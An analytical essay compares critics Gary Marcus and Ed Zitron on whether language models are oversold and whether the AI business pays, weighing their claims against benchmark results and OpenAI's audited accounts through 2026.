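# Ed Zitron and Gary Marcus: where two critics of generative AI agree and disagree

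## Who Marcus and Zitron are, and how they cite each other

Gary Marcus and Ed Zitron are two of the best-known critics of generative AI, the kind of AI that produces text, images, code or sound. Most of it, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, runs on large language models (LLMs), neural networks that learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Marcus is a cognitive scientist who has criticised neural networks in public since 1992. Zitron is a writer, podcaster and publicist who took up the subject in late 2023. Both hold that LLMs do less, and earn less, than the companies selling them claim. They agree much less about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across all or nearly all cognitive tasks. Marcus expects it eventually, while Zitron treats talk of it as marketing.

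### Gary Marcus

Marcus came to AI from the study of the mind. In a 2021 Carnegie Council interview, *Time for an Honest Scientific Discourse on AI & Deep Learning*, he called understanding the mind his "first true love" and said his book *Kluge* was about the ways the human mind is not very impressive. He is professor emeritus of psychology and neural science at New York University. He has also run companies, and in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Gary Marcus*, the host introduced him as the founder of Robust AI and of Geometric Intelligence, a machine-learning firm that Uber bought in 2016.

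Marcus was criticizing neural networks long before ChatGPT. In *Casey (Newton) Strikes Out*, a 2024 post on his Substack newsletter, he recalls warning in 1998 that such networks would have trouble with abstract reasoning and outlier cases. The essay that made him notorious among AI developers, "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", came out in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT. It criticized scaling, which means improving a model by giving it more data, computing power and size without changing its basic design. He argued that scaling alone would not fix the weakness in abstraction or stop hallucinations, the false statements that LLMs present as fact. In *CONFIRMED*, a later post, Marcus says that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, openly mocked him, and that he took a jibe by its chief executive, Sam Altman, about a "mediocre deep learning skeptic" as meant for him.

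Marcus's 2024 book *Taming Silicon Valley* extended his criticism from engineering to the industry's conduct. According to *'Not on the Best Path'*, Hoffmann's interview with Marcus for the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, the book's main claim is that AI is on a poor path both technically and morally.

Critics see a personal interest behind Marcus's arguments. He has promoted neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules, symbols or programs, for decades, and every setback for pure scaling strengthens his side of that old scientific argument. He is open about this advocacy and, in the 2024 post, lists it among the things he got right. He also concedes there that AI systems solved Winograd schemas, pronoun puzzles meant to test common sense, sooner than he had imagined. His interest is a reason to check his verdicts on new models against other evidence,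 but a weak reason to dismiss them, since a researcher who believes one method is limited will naturally work on another.

### Ed Zitron

Zitron has no research background in AI. According to Wikipedia's *Ed Zitron*, he was a video-games journalist in Britain until about 2008, then went into public relations, worked for a firm in New York, and founded his own agency, EZPR, in 2013. He has written two books about public relations, a trade he has also criticised.

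Zitron is known for his newsletter, *Where's Your Ed At*, and his weekly podcast, Cool Zone Media's *Better Offline*, whose stated subject is the tech industry's influence on society and its pursuit of growth at all costs. Esquire, Vulture and The Information put the podcast on their best-of-2024 lists, according to Multitude's *Ed Zitron is Pissed Off About Big Tech*, which also announced a book with Penguin Random House, *Why Everything Stopped Working*, for late 2026. In a January 2026 interview for The Guardian, *Ed Zitron on big tech, backlash, boom and bust*, Rose (2026) described him as a cult figure who was less of an outsider than he had been.

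Zitron described how he became a critic in *AI's Biggest Skeptic Sees a Bubble* (Bateman and Zitron, 2025), a podcast episode from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank. He dates his interest to November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Altman and the staff rallied to him in a way that struck Zitron as cultish. He looked at the product and was not impressed. Then he looked for figures on what the large tech companies earned or lost on AI, and found that they would not discuss either. In June 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI could lose $5 billion that year. From then on he wrote mainly about the losses, especially the cost of inference, which is running a trained model to answer requests. He became one of the earliest and loudest proponents of the claim that AI is a bubble, meaning that investment and company valuations far exceed what the business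 can earn.

WIRED reported in October 2025 that Zitron's PR firm, EZPR, has had AI companies among its clients, which critics find hard to reconcile with his writing. These clients weaken the impression that he has no stake in the industry he attacks, but they hardly explain his conclusions, since they give him a commercial reason to praise AI. He is probably under more pressure from the audience of his newsletter, podcast and book, who come for the attacks and would be disappointed if he changed his mind. Marcus, who has a newsletter and several books, faces some of the same pressure.

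### The dispute with Casey Newton

Marcus and Zitron were linked most publicly in December 2024, because of an article by Casey Newton, who runs the tech newsletter Platformer and co-hosts the New York Times podcast *Hard Fork*. Newton published *The phony comforts of AI skepticism* in Platformer on 5 December, just after a conference in Berkeley where engineers, safety researchers and policy people discussed the dangers of advanced AI. He was struck by how much their views differed from those of the critics he read online. He sorted AI's critics into two camps. The first, mostly outside the industry, holds that "AI is fake and sucks", and the second, mostly people who build or study the systems, holds that AI is "real and dangerous". Newton placed himself in the second camp.

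By "real" Newton meant a genuine innovation that would probably sustain a large and profitable industry. He cited ChatGPT's 300 million weekly users, the $250 billion that tech companies planned to spend on AI infrastructure the following year, and uses ranging from detecting bank fraud to restoring the lost voice of a patient with the nerve disease ALS. The first camp, as he understood it, believes that LLMs predict text and do not understand concepts as people do, so they cannot become superintelligent. It also believes that making them bigger brings shrinking gains and that these limits are permanent, so Silicon Valley will probably never recover its investment. He added a conclusion that he said skeptics rarely state outright: superintelligence is unlikely to arrive soon, if ever, and LLMs will go the way of NFTs, the digital collectibles whose market collapsed. Newton wrote that he had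 come to associate this view with Gary Marcus.

The "phony comfort" of the title is the belief that AI is a passing fad. Newton feared that people who believe this would not prepare for systems that keep improving, and would overlook the harm AI already does.

Marcus answered the next day in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*. He agreed that AI needs real regulation, that nobody can guarantee an AI system will be honest or harmless, and that society should prepare for AGI now, even if there is only a 5% chance that he is wrong about diminishing returns. But he rejected how Newton had classified him. He wrote that he always says AGI will come, but not soon and not without new ideas, and that he expects LLMs to survive as one tool among many in hybrid systems. He had told Newton this by email before Newton's essay appeared.

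He also thought the two camps rested on a false choice, because an AI system can be overrated and still be dangerous. In his view, a model with no grasp of facts is well suited to producing propaganda, and a model that hallucinates could end up choosing targets for weapons.

Marcus is right about what he believes, and Newton's own essay shows it. In Platformer, Newton quotes him saying that AI "WILL DEFINITELY improve" and concedes that he does not exactly say AI is fake. Newton still argued that Marcus's arguments are "extremely useful" to people who do say so, because they supply academic credentials. Marcus objected to answering for opinions he does not hold, but Newton's point about audiences stands, because a reader can accept Marcus's claim that scaling is failing and ignore the warning that goes with it.

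Zitron fits Newton's first camp far better, but Newton did not mention him. Marcus included Zitron in a list of fifteen critics whom Newton had ignored. In complaining that Newton conflated generative AI with AI in general, Marcus also linked the dispute over scaling to "the discussion around economics that Ed Zitron and I each often raise". He wrote that the underlying question in both is whether more data and computing power can turn generative AI into AGI. Marcus therefore sees the spending as a bet on a scientific hypothesis that he thinks is false, whereas Zitron mostly compares what the companies spend with what they take in, which does not depend on AGI.

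Zitron wrote on the social network Bluesky that the rhetoric of Newton's essay was "disgraceful", and Marcus quoted the remark in his reply.

A second round followed within days, when Newton defended himself in Platformer's *What I learned from the “AI is fake and sucks” debate*. Marcus described a passage about bloggers and their financial analyses as "likely aimed at Ed Zitron, and perhaps myself". He replied that Newton had not addressed facts that he and Zitron had both been stressing: the missing profits, the growing competition, the poor results of Microsoft's OpenAI-powered Copilot and the rising cost of scaling. Marcus also drew on Zitron's criticism of the technology press, as well as his analysis of company accounts, by quoting a passage in which Zitron accused Newton of repeating Mark Zuckerberg's claims about the metaverse to keep his access to Zuckerberg.

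Zitron returned to the affair in late March 2025, when he opened a newsletter with Newton's essay. Marcus had called the essay a misrepresentation. Zitron left the detailed rebuttal to the tech writer Edward Ongweso Jr. and questioned motives instead, accusing Newton and his co-host Kevin Roose of running a cynical marketing campaign for the industry.

Other writers thought there were more than two camps. Cognitive Resonance's *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?*, a taxonomy by the educator Benjamin Riley, proposes at least nine, as the programmer Willison (2024) noted when linking to it.

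### Zitron on Marcus, and a shared podcast episode

Readers had begun to treat Marcus's and Zitron's work as halves of one argument. *Has Ed Zitron Found the Fatal Flaw with OpenAI*, published by the finance blog Naked Capitalism on 13 November 2025, discussed Zitron's figures on OpenAI's inference costs and called Marcus's work on the performance of the models a "de facto" companion to Zitron's work on the finances.

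Zitron gave his clearest acknowledgement of Marcus eight days later. Jon Bateman, host of the Carnegie podcast, asked how Zitron had come to be among the first to call AI a bubble. Zitron replied that there were others, and that Marcus, for example, "was very early on the diminishing returns of large language models". The credit is brief, but it shows that Zitron takes his technical premise from Marcus.

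Bateman suggested that Marcus leads a group that criticizes the technology, while Zitron leads one that criticizes the finances. He asked whether someone who believes in the bubble has to believe that the technology is bad. Zitron replied that one can think the technology "sucks" without hating it, that LLMs are not a bad idea on their face, and that he had written a good deal about the technical side himself. But he said the finances override whatever hope there is. He also said that the models had run into the limits of scaling and that what people see today is "pretty much what they're always gonna be like".

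In December 2024 Marcus wrote that diminishing returns do not mean zero improvement, and that the slowdown called for new approaches. Zitron credits Marcus with observing the diminishing returns, but draws a stronger and riskier forecast from them than Marcus did.

Bateman's division also fits Marcus imperfectly, because he was making financial predictions before the losses became Zitron's main subject. Platformer quotes him saying in 2023 that the generative AI field, at least at its valuations then, might come to "a fairly swift end", and Marcus says he published seven economic predictions in March 2024. His post declaring his scaling forecast confirmed has a subtitle about the "likely financial collapse" of the bubble. Each man therefore makes both the technical and the financial argument, and cites the other on the one where he has less standing. Their agreement should count for less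 than two separate findings would. If models kept improving quickly, that would directly weaken Marcus's argument and remove one of the supports for Zitron's.

On 20 February 2026, Longview's *The Last Invention*, a documentary podcast series about the race to build AGI, released "The AI Skeptics", an episode with interviews of Zitron, Marcus and the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan. Its producers divided the skeptics into three camps. The "AI Is Grift" camp regards the AGI race as a con by the tech industry. The "Wrong Path" camp thinks LLMs cannot reach AGI without new ideas. The "AI as Normal Technology" camp, named after a paper by Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, thinks AI is powerful but that institutions will adopt it slowly. The episode notes list the guests in the same order as the camps, with Zitron under grift and Marcus under wrong path.

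This classification is better than Newton's, which would have grouped both men together. Calling something a grift implies that its sellers are dishonest, but engineers could sincerely spend a trillion dollars on the wrong approach.

The documented dealings between Marcus and Zitron are these citations and separate interviews in one episode. There is no record of a joint interview, panel or *Better Offline* conversation between them, though they may well have talked, in public or in private. The record supports describing them as allies of convenience who read each other's work and share an opponent.

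## Their shared claim that language models are oversold

The view that language models are oversold combines three claims: that the models are unreliable, that they have stopped improving, and that pure scaling will not produce AGI. One of these could be true and another false, since models could improve for years and stay unreliable, and other methods could keep improving them after scaling stopped working. Marcus and Zitron agree that the models are unreliable and that scaling alone will not produce AGI. Zitron has also said that the models are no longer getting better, which is the claim that recent results contradict most directly.

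### Marcus's argument

In his interview with Hoffmann, Marcus described neural networks as function approximators. During training, an algorithm adjusts a network's internal numbers until its outputs come close to the right ones for many example inputs. An LLM approximates how people use language, and Marcus grants that it does this extremely well. But he objects that a network can approximate a function without learning it.

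Marcus demonstrated the difference in 1998 with the function f(x) = x, where the right answer repeats the input. He wrote the numbers in binary and trained small networks on even numbers only. The networks then copied some even numbers that weren't in the training data, but they failed systematically on odd ones.

This happens because every even number ends in 0 in binary (4 is 0100, 6 is 0110 and 10 is 1010). A person who studied these examples would conclude that the task is to copy the number. But a network that always puts 0 in the last place also gets every example right, so training never corrects it. Given 7, which is 0111, such a network tends to answer 0110, which is 6.

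Marcus concluded that networks are good at interpolating between their examples and poor at extrapolating beyond them. Researchers now call the problem distribution shift, and he thinks today's far larger networks still have it. He told Hoffmann that six Apple researchers had found much the same weakness in current systems. In *GPT-5*, a newsletter post from August 2025, he also cited an Arizona State University study of chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. The study's abstract called this reasoning "a brittle mirage" that vanishes beyond the training data.

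Marcus next turns to world models, meaning internal representations of things and how they behave. He says LLMs have no real representation of a man, a woman or a boat, and he thinks this is why they botch river-crossing puzzles, offering solutions that resemble the right one but contain absurd twists or items that weren't in the question. He gives a similar explanation for their failure to follow instructions such as "don't hallucinate". A system that models how people use words has no separate stock of facts to check a sentence against, and a false sentence can be typical English.

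The case that more data and computing power would cure this rests largely on a 2020 OpenAI paper, which found that a model's error in predicting text falls as a power law. The relationship is roughly L ∝ C^(−α), where L is the error, C is the computing power used in training and α is a small positive number. Each tenfold increase in C therefore cuts L by the same proportion. Marcus (2025), in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, repeated two objections that he first made in 2022. The first is that predicting words differs from comprehending them, so a falling L may not measure what matters. The second is that the law is only an observed trend that might stop, like the decades-long trend in chip production known as Moore's Law. His 1998 experiment suggests a third objection, since training those networks on more even numbers would never have taught them about odd ones.

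GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, looked to Marcus like proof that language models were oversold. Altman had compared using it to talking to a PhD-level expert. Within hours, users were posting examples of familiar errors, and the model still had trouble following the rules of chess. On the betting site Polymarket, the odds that OpenAI would have the best model at the end of the month fell from 75% to 14% in an hour. About 3,000 people successfully petitioned to get an older model back. Marcus conceded that GPT-5 was "not a terrible model", but he judged it barely better than its rival Grok 4, and worse on ARC-AGI-2, a test built from unfamiliar visual puzzles.

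Much of this reception showed what people had expected. The bet compared OpenAI with its competitors, so it could collapse even while the whole field advanced. People may also want an old model back because they liked its manner. The chess errors bear more directly on his argument, because the rules of chess are short, explicit and appear often in the training data.

### The neurosymbolic remedy

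In an ordinary computer program, the function that the 1998 networks failed to learn can be written in one line, `return x`. It works for any number because x is a symbol that can stand for any value. But hand-written rules cope badly with photographs and casual speech, which networks handle well. Neurosymbolic AI tries to get the strengths of both by combining them.

Marcus compares the combination to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's two systems of thought, one fast and reflexive, the other slow and deliberate. His favourite example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which he classes as neurosymbolic. He told Hoffmann that the combination would not be enough to build a system that can watch something and work out how it functions. According to Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson*, a summary of a 2026 talk, he expects the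 remaining problems, such as building better world models and reasoning about time and space, to take at least a decade to solve.

### Zitron's version

Zitron relies much less on theory. He told Bateman in November 2025 that LLMs are "probabilistic models, even at scale". They sample each next word from a range of likely ones, so the same request can produce different answers. He guessed that a model that did a job 900 times might get it wrong anywhere from ten to 300 times, and that the user couldn't know the number in advance. He also described a friend, a health and safety physicist, who asked ChatGPT how to put out certain chemical fires and several times got advice that would have caused an explosion.

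The danger is real, but randomness is a poor explanation of it. Once trained, Marcus's 1998 networks always gave the same answer to the same input, and they were still wrong about odd numbers. A system that errs at random can also be very useful if something catches the errors. If each attempt independently has a 50% chance of success and a reliable test picks out the successes, five attempts produce at least one success with probability 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. The programmer Luu makes the practical version of this point in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, a hostile review from 2026. He had noted in 2024 that AI could write halfway decent code if a program ran it in a loop until the code compiled and passed its tests.

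Marcus's account is better here because it predicts where the loop will fail. If a problem is far from anything in the training data, a hundred attempts may all go wrong in the same way. In much of life, there is also no reliable way to test an answer.

Zitron also made arguments about progress. He said that the companies were running out of high-quality training data and measured their models on benchmarks "rigged in their favor", naming SWE-bench, a test of software repair. He too cited GPT-5 as a disappointment. His argument about data left out a point Marcus had made nine months earlier, that companies can generate huge amounts of new data in mathematics and coding and verify it automatically.

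Zitron takes from Marcus the claims that language models are unreliable and that they are hitting a wall. He leaves out Marcus's explanation in terms of distribution shift, his point that the models lack world models, and his proposed remedy. When Bateman suggested that the money going into AI might pay for a different approach, perhaps a neurosymbolic one, Zitron answered that he had seen no sign of the companies working on anything except LLMs.

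That helps explain why his forecasts were so flat. Luu quotes him saying in December 2024 that generative AI products had been "trapped in amber for over a year", and in January 2026 that models were "basically the same as they were a year ago". In February 2026 the host of *The AI Skeptics*, by Mills, Boll and colleagues (2026), asked Zitron whether so much money and talent might produce something transformational. According to Things I Know Nothing About's *AI's Loudest Critic Argues with His Soul, Not His Brain*, Zitron replied, "No. We are at the limits of what these things can do." That wording comes second-hand from an unsigned critique that is plainly hostile to him, but it is close to the forecast he had given Bateman three months earlier.

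### Results since then

Within ten months, benchmark scores had made that position very hard to hold.

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid for and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025), which introduced the benchmark, reported 2.5% for the best agent. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

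ARC-AGI-3 puts a model in unfamiliar environments, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* reported that the leading models scored under 1% when the test launched in March 2026. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70.3% on the standard test setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The same model scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, the test Marcus had used to criticize GPT-5.

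Zitron's complaint about rigged benchmarks does not account for these results. ARC Prize, which runs the ARC tests, verified the 100% score itself, and the freelance projects are jobs that somebody needed done. However, developers had eight months to train on puzzles like those in ARC-AGI-3, so the score is weaker evidence against Marcus, who would say that the training data had become more similar to the puzzles. Even if he is right about that, the models improved a great deal.

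The results in mathematics are more spectacular but a less decisive test of Marcus's claims. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede list a series of them from 2026: a disproof of an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős in May, a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem in fluid dynamics in September, and hundreds of further results from OpenAI in October. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had used the company's models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. Aaronson (2026) noted in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof fills 17.4 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean.

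Three days later Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which Aaronson covered in a later post, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The theorem concerns the permanent of a matrix, which has the same formula as the determinant except that every term has a plus sign. A computer can calculate the determinant using a number of additions and multiplications that grows no faster than a fixed power of the matrix's size. The proofs establish that no such method exists for the permanent. The question had been open since the late 1970s.

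In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) called the Riemann result "truly, genuinely amazing" but cautioned against generalizing from it. He wrote that Alpöge had guided the work for months and that it also depended on Lean and on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics that people had built over years. Fields such as medicine and business have nothing comparable and rarely allow formal verification. He compared the moment to 1997, when IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov and little else changed.

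Marcus's point about verification is a good one, and he had already made it in February 2025. He predicted then that giving models more computing time to reason would help in mathematics and coding, where a machine can check the answers, but was unlikely to work well in the open-ended world. He was right about mathematics and coding. After OpenAI's October results, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* that the system could be a real step toward AGI or just a clever use of Lean with no generality, and that OpenAI had disclosed too little for anyone to tell.

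The Deep Blue comparison is much weaker. Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude models also write software and take on freelance projects. Lean mainly checks proofs, so something else had to find this one. Marcus was also wrong about the proof's length, through no fault of his own. He cited 250,000 pages, a figure Alpöge had announced and then admitted was a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real figure as about 60,000 and reports that the Mathlib Initiative and the organisation behind Lean both have full confidence in the proof.

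The second half of his 2025 prediction has held up less well than the first. Scores on freelance projects, which no proof checker can certify, rose from 2.5% to 41.3%. But the best agent still fell short on nearly six projects in ten, which supports him and Zitron on reliability. A client who has to inspect every delivery saves much less than the 41.3% score suggests.

### Claude Code and the neurosymbolic prediction

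Marcus's broader reply to the newer systems is that they work because their makers quietly took his advice. His main example is Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally exposed the product's source code by including a debugging file in a routine update, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026). In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus pointed to one 3,167-line component made up largely of if-then rules, with 486 branch points and up to twelve levels of nesting. He wrote that Claude Code is better because it is neurosymbolic, and that scaling had nothing to do with it. In World Science Festival's *The Uncomfortable Truth About AI “Reasoning”*, he extended the claim to the whole industry, saying that the "harness", the software that companies wrap around a model, "is really symbolic AI".

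Some of this is fair. Marcus had already argued for the position in a 2001 book. A model that runs code or calls a proof checker is a hybrid of roughly the kind he wanted, and the old slogan "scale is all you need" is less convincing now.

But his claim about causes goes well beyond the evidence. Almost all software contains if-then rules. If wrapping a model in them makes a product neurosymbolic, then nearly every AI product qualifies, and no product's success could be evidence against him. The leaked code shows that Anthropic put rules around its model, but not how much of the performance comes from them. Measuring that would require running different models in the same harness. The ARC-AGI-3 scores allow a rough version of that comparison. Adapting the setup raised GPT-6.2 Astra's score by about 30 points, whereas newer models had already raised scores on the standard setup from under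 1% to 70%. At least on that test, most of the gain seems to have come from the models.

Marcus's forecast that hybrids would win has also come true in a weaker form than the one he argued for. He originally argued that the neural network itself was at fault because it could not extrapolate and had no explicit model of the world. A loop that runs tests and rejects bad code fixes neither problem. If systems with such a loop do valuable work anyway, that work needs less of a world model than he used to suggest. He can answer that he calls Claude Code only a starting point, and still an unpredictable one.

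None of this shows that scaling alone will reach AGI, because the newer models differ from their predecessors in much more than size. They reason at length before answering and they use tools. The claim that scaling alone will not reach AGI has therefore not been refuted, partly because the leading companies no longer rely on scaling alone and so are not testing it.

Zitron gave his nearest equivalent to this reply in June 2026, before the autumn results, on Newcomer Podcast's *Ed Zitron Unfiltered on OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). He said he had never disputed that LLMs "can do some code". He also said each new Anthropic model seemed to get worse, and cited users' complaints about the latest one. When his host said the consensus was that models had improved, Zitron asked why people then talk almost entirely about code. This question comes close to Marcus's point about fields where a machine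 can check the answers, but Zitron did not develop it into an account of what the models can and cannot learn. He kept returning to price, arguing that people who find the models useful are judging them while paying a fraction of what they cost to run.

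## Their shared claim that the AI business does not pay

Zitron argues that AI companies spend more on running their models than customers pay them, and that they disguise this by charging too little. He predicts that customers will leave when prices rise, and that the owners of the data centres built for those customers will then be unable to repay their debts. Marcus expects much the same outcome, but he bases this on the weaknesses of the models and the competition between the firms that sell them.

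### Zitron's chain

Zitron made the fullest version of this argument in *AI's Economics Don't Make Sense*, published in April 2026. He argues that a flat monthly fee suits a gym because the owner knows roughly what each member will cost. The cost of an LLM subscriber varies enormously, since one person asks an occasional question and another has the model rewrite a codebase. Zitron says Anthropic until recently let subscribers use $8 or more of computing for every dollar they paid. His best example is GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that Copilot was losing more than $20 a month on the average user of a $10 plan, and in April 2026 Microsoft announced that it would start charging by usage.

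But heavy users are weak evidence about the average user. The journalist Kelsey Piper, in The Argument's *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot*, compares them to the hungriest guests at an all-you-can-eat restaurant, which can lose money on those guests and still do well overall. Zitron also bases some of his figures on the list prices developers pay, which overstate the cost of providing the service if they include a profit.

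Zitron then asks who would pay the full price. Anthropic's documentation puts the average cost of Claude Code at about $13 per developer per working day, and below $30 for 90% of users. At $30 a day each and 21 days a month, a team of ten would spend $75,600 a year. Zitron doubts that many businesses would pay this for a gain they can't measure, and he notes that Uber used up its 2026 AI budget within a few months. But Uber's overspending is poor evidence of weak demand, and $7,560 per developer is about 6% of the median American software engineer's pay, which The Argument puts at $130,000. A tool that saved each engineer a little over three weeks of work a year would pay for itself.

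The last link is debt. Zitron models a data centre that earns $1,063 million a year from renting out Nvidia chips. Electricity, upkeep and the fee for the building cost $316 million a year, and the $3.1 billion of equipment loses $521 million in value each year. That leaves about $226 million, though Zitron calculates $168.6 million. He then supposes that the owner borrowed $2.8 billion at 6%, and calculates that loan payments of $649 million a year would bring the margin down to about minus 40%.

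This counts the cost of the chips twice, once as depreciation and again as repayment of the loan that bought them. In cash terms, the owner takes in $1,063 million and pays out $965 million, a margin of about 9%. Zitron's broader point still holds, because that margin disappears if a tenth of the capacity goes unused.

By Zitron's count, two tenants, OpenAI and Anthropic, account for half the data-centre capacity under construction. The database company Oracle is the most exposed. Zitron estimates that Oracle's sites for OpenAI will cost more than $340 billion, and that it has already taken on about $115 billion of debt for them. He also cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had missed its revenue targets and that its finance chief, Sarah Friar, worried about paying for future computing contracts.

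### The November 2025 estimate

Zitron tried hardest to prove the first link. Altman told reporters in August 2025 that OpenAI was "profitable on inference", a claim Zitron rejected in *OpenAI Burned $4.1 Billion More Than We Knew*, on Where's Your Ed At. His main evidence was a set of leaked documents that he published in November 2025 in *Here's How Much OpenAI Spends On Inference*. They listed what OpenAI spent on inference at Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and what it paid Microsoft under an agreement to share 20% of its revenue. Dividing those payments by 0.2 gives OpenAI's implied revenue.

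| Period | Inference on Azure | Paid to Microsoft | Implied revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $3.76 billion | $0.49 billion | $2.47 billion |
| January to September 2025 | $8.67 billion | $0.87 billion | $4.33 billion |
| Total | $12.43 billion | $1.36 billion | $6.80 billion |

On these figures OpenAI spent about $1.83 on inference for every dollar it took in.

The revenue estimate is right only if the payments equal 20% of everything OpenAI earned. The Decoder's *Leaked finances hint that OpenAI's inference may be swallowing its revenue* pointed out that Microsoft also owed OpenAI a share of some of its own AI sales. If Microsoft's share was subtracted from the leaked payments, the estimate would be too low. The cost figures leave out any inference OpenAI bought from other cloud companies, but they may include models that OpenAI ran for its own research.

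Zitron acknowledged that his totals could be missing some revenue and called them minimums, but he wrote that he could see no path to the $13 billion OpenAI expected for 2025. *OpenAI's First Half Results* (Palazzolo, Efrati and Weinberg, 2025) had already reported shareholder disclosures that put revenue for the first half of that year at $4.3 billion, nearly double the $2.27 billion his totals implied.

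### What the audited accounts settled

Seven months later Zitron obtained the audited accounts themselves, and the Financial Times verified them. It was a real scoop, and it contradicted him. These are the main lines as published by Zitron, in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, with gross profit (revenue minus the cost of revenue) added:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
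|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.70 billion | $13.07 billion |
| Cost of revenue | $2.65 billion | $7.50 billion |
| Gross profit | $1.05 billion | $5.57 billion |
| Sales and marketing | $1.11 billion | $5.73 billion |
| Research and development | $7.81 billion | $19.18 billion |
| General and administrative | $0.91 billion | $1.57 billion |
| Operating loss | $8.78 billion | $20.92 billion |

Zitron led with a larger loss for 2025, $38.5 billion. Much of that came from an accounting charge, recorded because the value of certain investors' rights rose with OpenAI's valuation. The operating loss is therefore a better guide to the business.

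In Obsolete's *Ed Zitron Just Disproved the Core Claim Behind His AI Bubble Case*, Garrison Lovely, a journalist himself hostile to the AI companies, concludes that OpenAI's gross margins contradict Zitron. They were 28% in 2024 and 43% in 2025, whereas Zitron had said in November 2025 that inference alone cost "two or three times what they are making in revenue". Lovely thinks the AI business is a bubble if each customer costs more to serve than they pay, because growth then brings bankruptcy closer. If each customer pays a little more than they cost, he thinks it is an expensive gamble, because enough growth can eventually cover even a huge research budget.

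An independent estimate had suggested the same. Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable?* put OpenAI's revenue while GPT-5 was its main model at about $6 billion and its inference costs at $4 billion, a gross margin of around 30%.

The two leaks are hard to reconcile. The first shows $8.67 billion of Azure inference in nine months, while the second shows only $6.05 billion paid to Microsoft as cost of revenue for the whole year. OpenAI also paid Microsoft $10.59 billion under research and development, so most likely much of the "inference" was research. The accounts also refuted Zitron's doubts about revenue. As late as April 2026 he had called the $13 billion "very unlikely", because by his figures OpenAI would have had to make $8 billion in a single quarter. Pixel Envy's *Credit Where Credit Is Due*, which praised the scoop, compared that claim with the audited total.

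One good objection from readers commenting on Lovely's article is that OpenAI's customers are themselves subsidised. A start-up that buys access to a model and resells it at a loss is passing its investors' money to OpenAI, and will stop buying when the money runs out. Zitron gives the example of Cursor, a coding tool built on other companies' models, which had a gross margin of minus 23% in January 2026. This makes OpenAI's revenue less secure, though it doesn't show that OpenAI loses money on inference. Nobody has published how much of that revenue comes from such buyers.

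Another objection is that OpenAI could be hiding the cost of discounted computing under sales and marketing. Only $527 million of that spending went to Microsoft, so it can't include much Azure computing, though OpenAI has other suppliers. The cost of serving free users probably isn't hidden there either. Lovely quotes a report in The Information that OpenAI already includes it in cost of revenue, and PitchBook's *An Eye on OpenAI* (2026) estimates it at about $2.9 billion. PitchBook also puts the gross margin at 33%, lower than the audited figures imply but still well above zero.

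Sales and marketing, as an ordinary expense, is a bigger problem for Lovely's argument. Between 2024 and 2025 OpenAI's gross profit rose by $4.5 billion, but its spending on sales and marketing rose by $4.6 billion, so none of the extra profit was left for research. PitchBook also reports that 41% of subscribers leave within a year, so OpenAI has to keep replacing them.

According to Obsolete, Zitron responded that training costs should count against the gross margin. Lovely called this moving the goalposts. That is true of it as a defence of Zitron's claim about inference, but it is stronger as an argument about profit. A company that stops training new models soon has an outdated product, so it has to keep spending on training for as long as rivals keep improving theirs. Lovely accepts that the spending may never end, but replies that revenue can outgrow it. This happened in 2025, when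 the operating loss fell from $2.37 to $1.60 per dollar of revenue, although the total loss more than doubled.

Zitron stood by his forecast. In July 2026 the Miami Herald reported his view that OpenAI could afford its computing that year only because it had raised $122 billion from investors.

### Marcus's route

Marcus made his economic argument without leaked accounts in *CONFIRMED*, his November 2024 newsletter post. He reasoned that companies pursuing the same method would end up with similar models. With no lasting advantage, they would compete on price, and expensive chips would leave little profit for anyone. Hallucinations would limit what businesses could safely use the models for. He also thought the highest valuations rested on the belief that scaling would lead to AGI, so they would fall once investors stopped believing it.

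Zitron expects companies to raise prices and lose customers, while Marcus expects competition to force prices down. Both could be right if companies can't cut prices because of their costs or raise them because of their rivals, which would be worse for them than either problem alone.

Marcus has been more right about prices than about revenue. The Argument puts the cost of using a model as good as GPT-4 at about a thousandth of what it was when GPT-4 came out. He predicted a price collapse on that scale. But revenue rose anyway, because people used the models far more and paid extra for the newest ones. Old models became a commodity, but the best ones have so far stayed far enough ahead for their makers to charge more.

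### The size of the market

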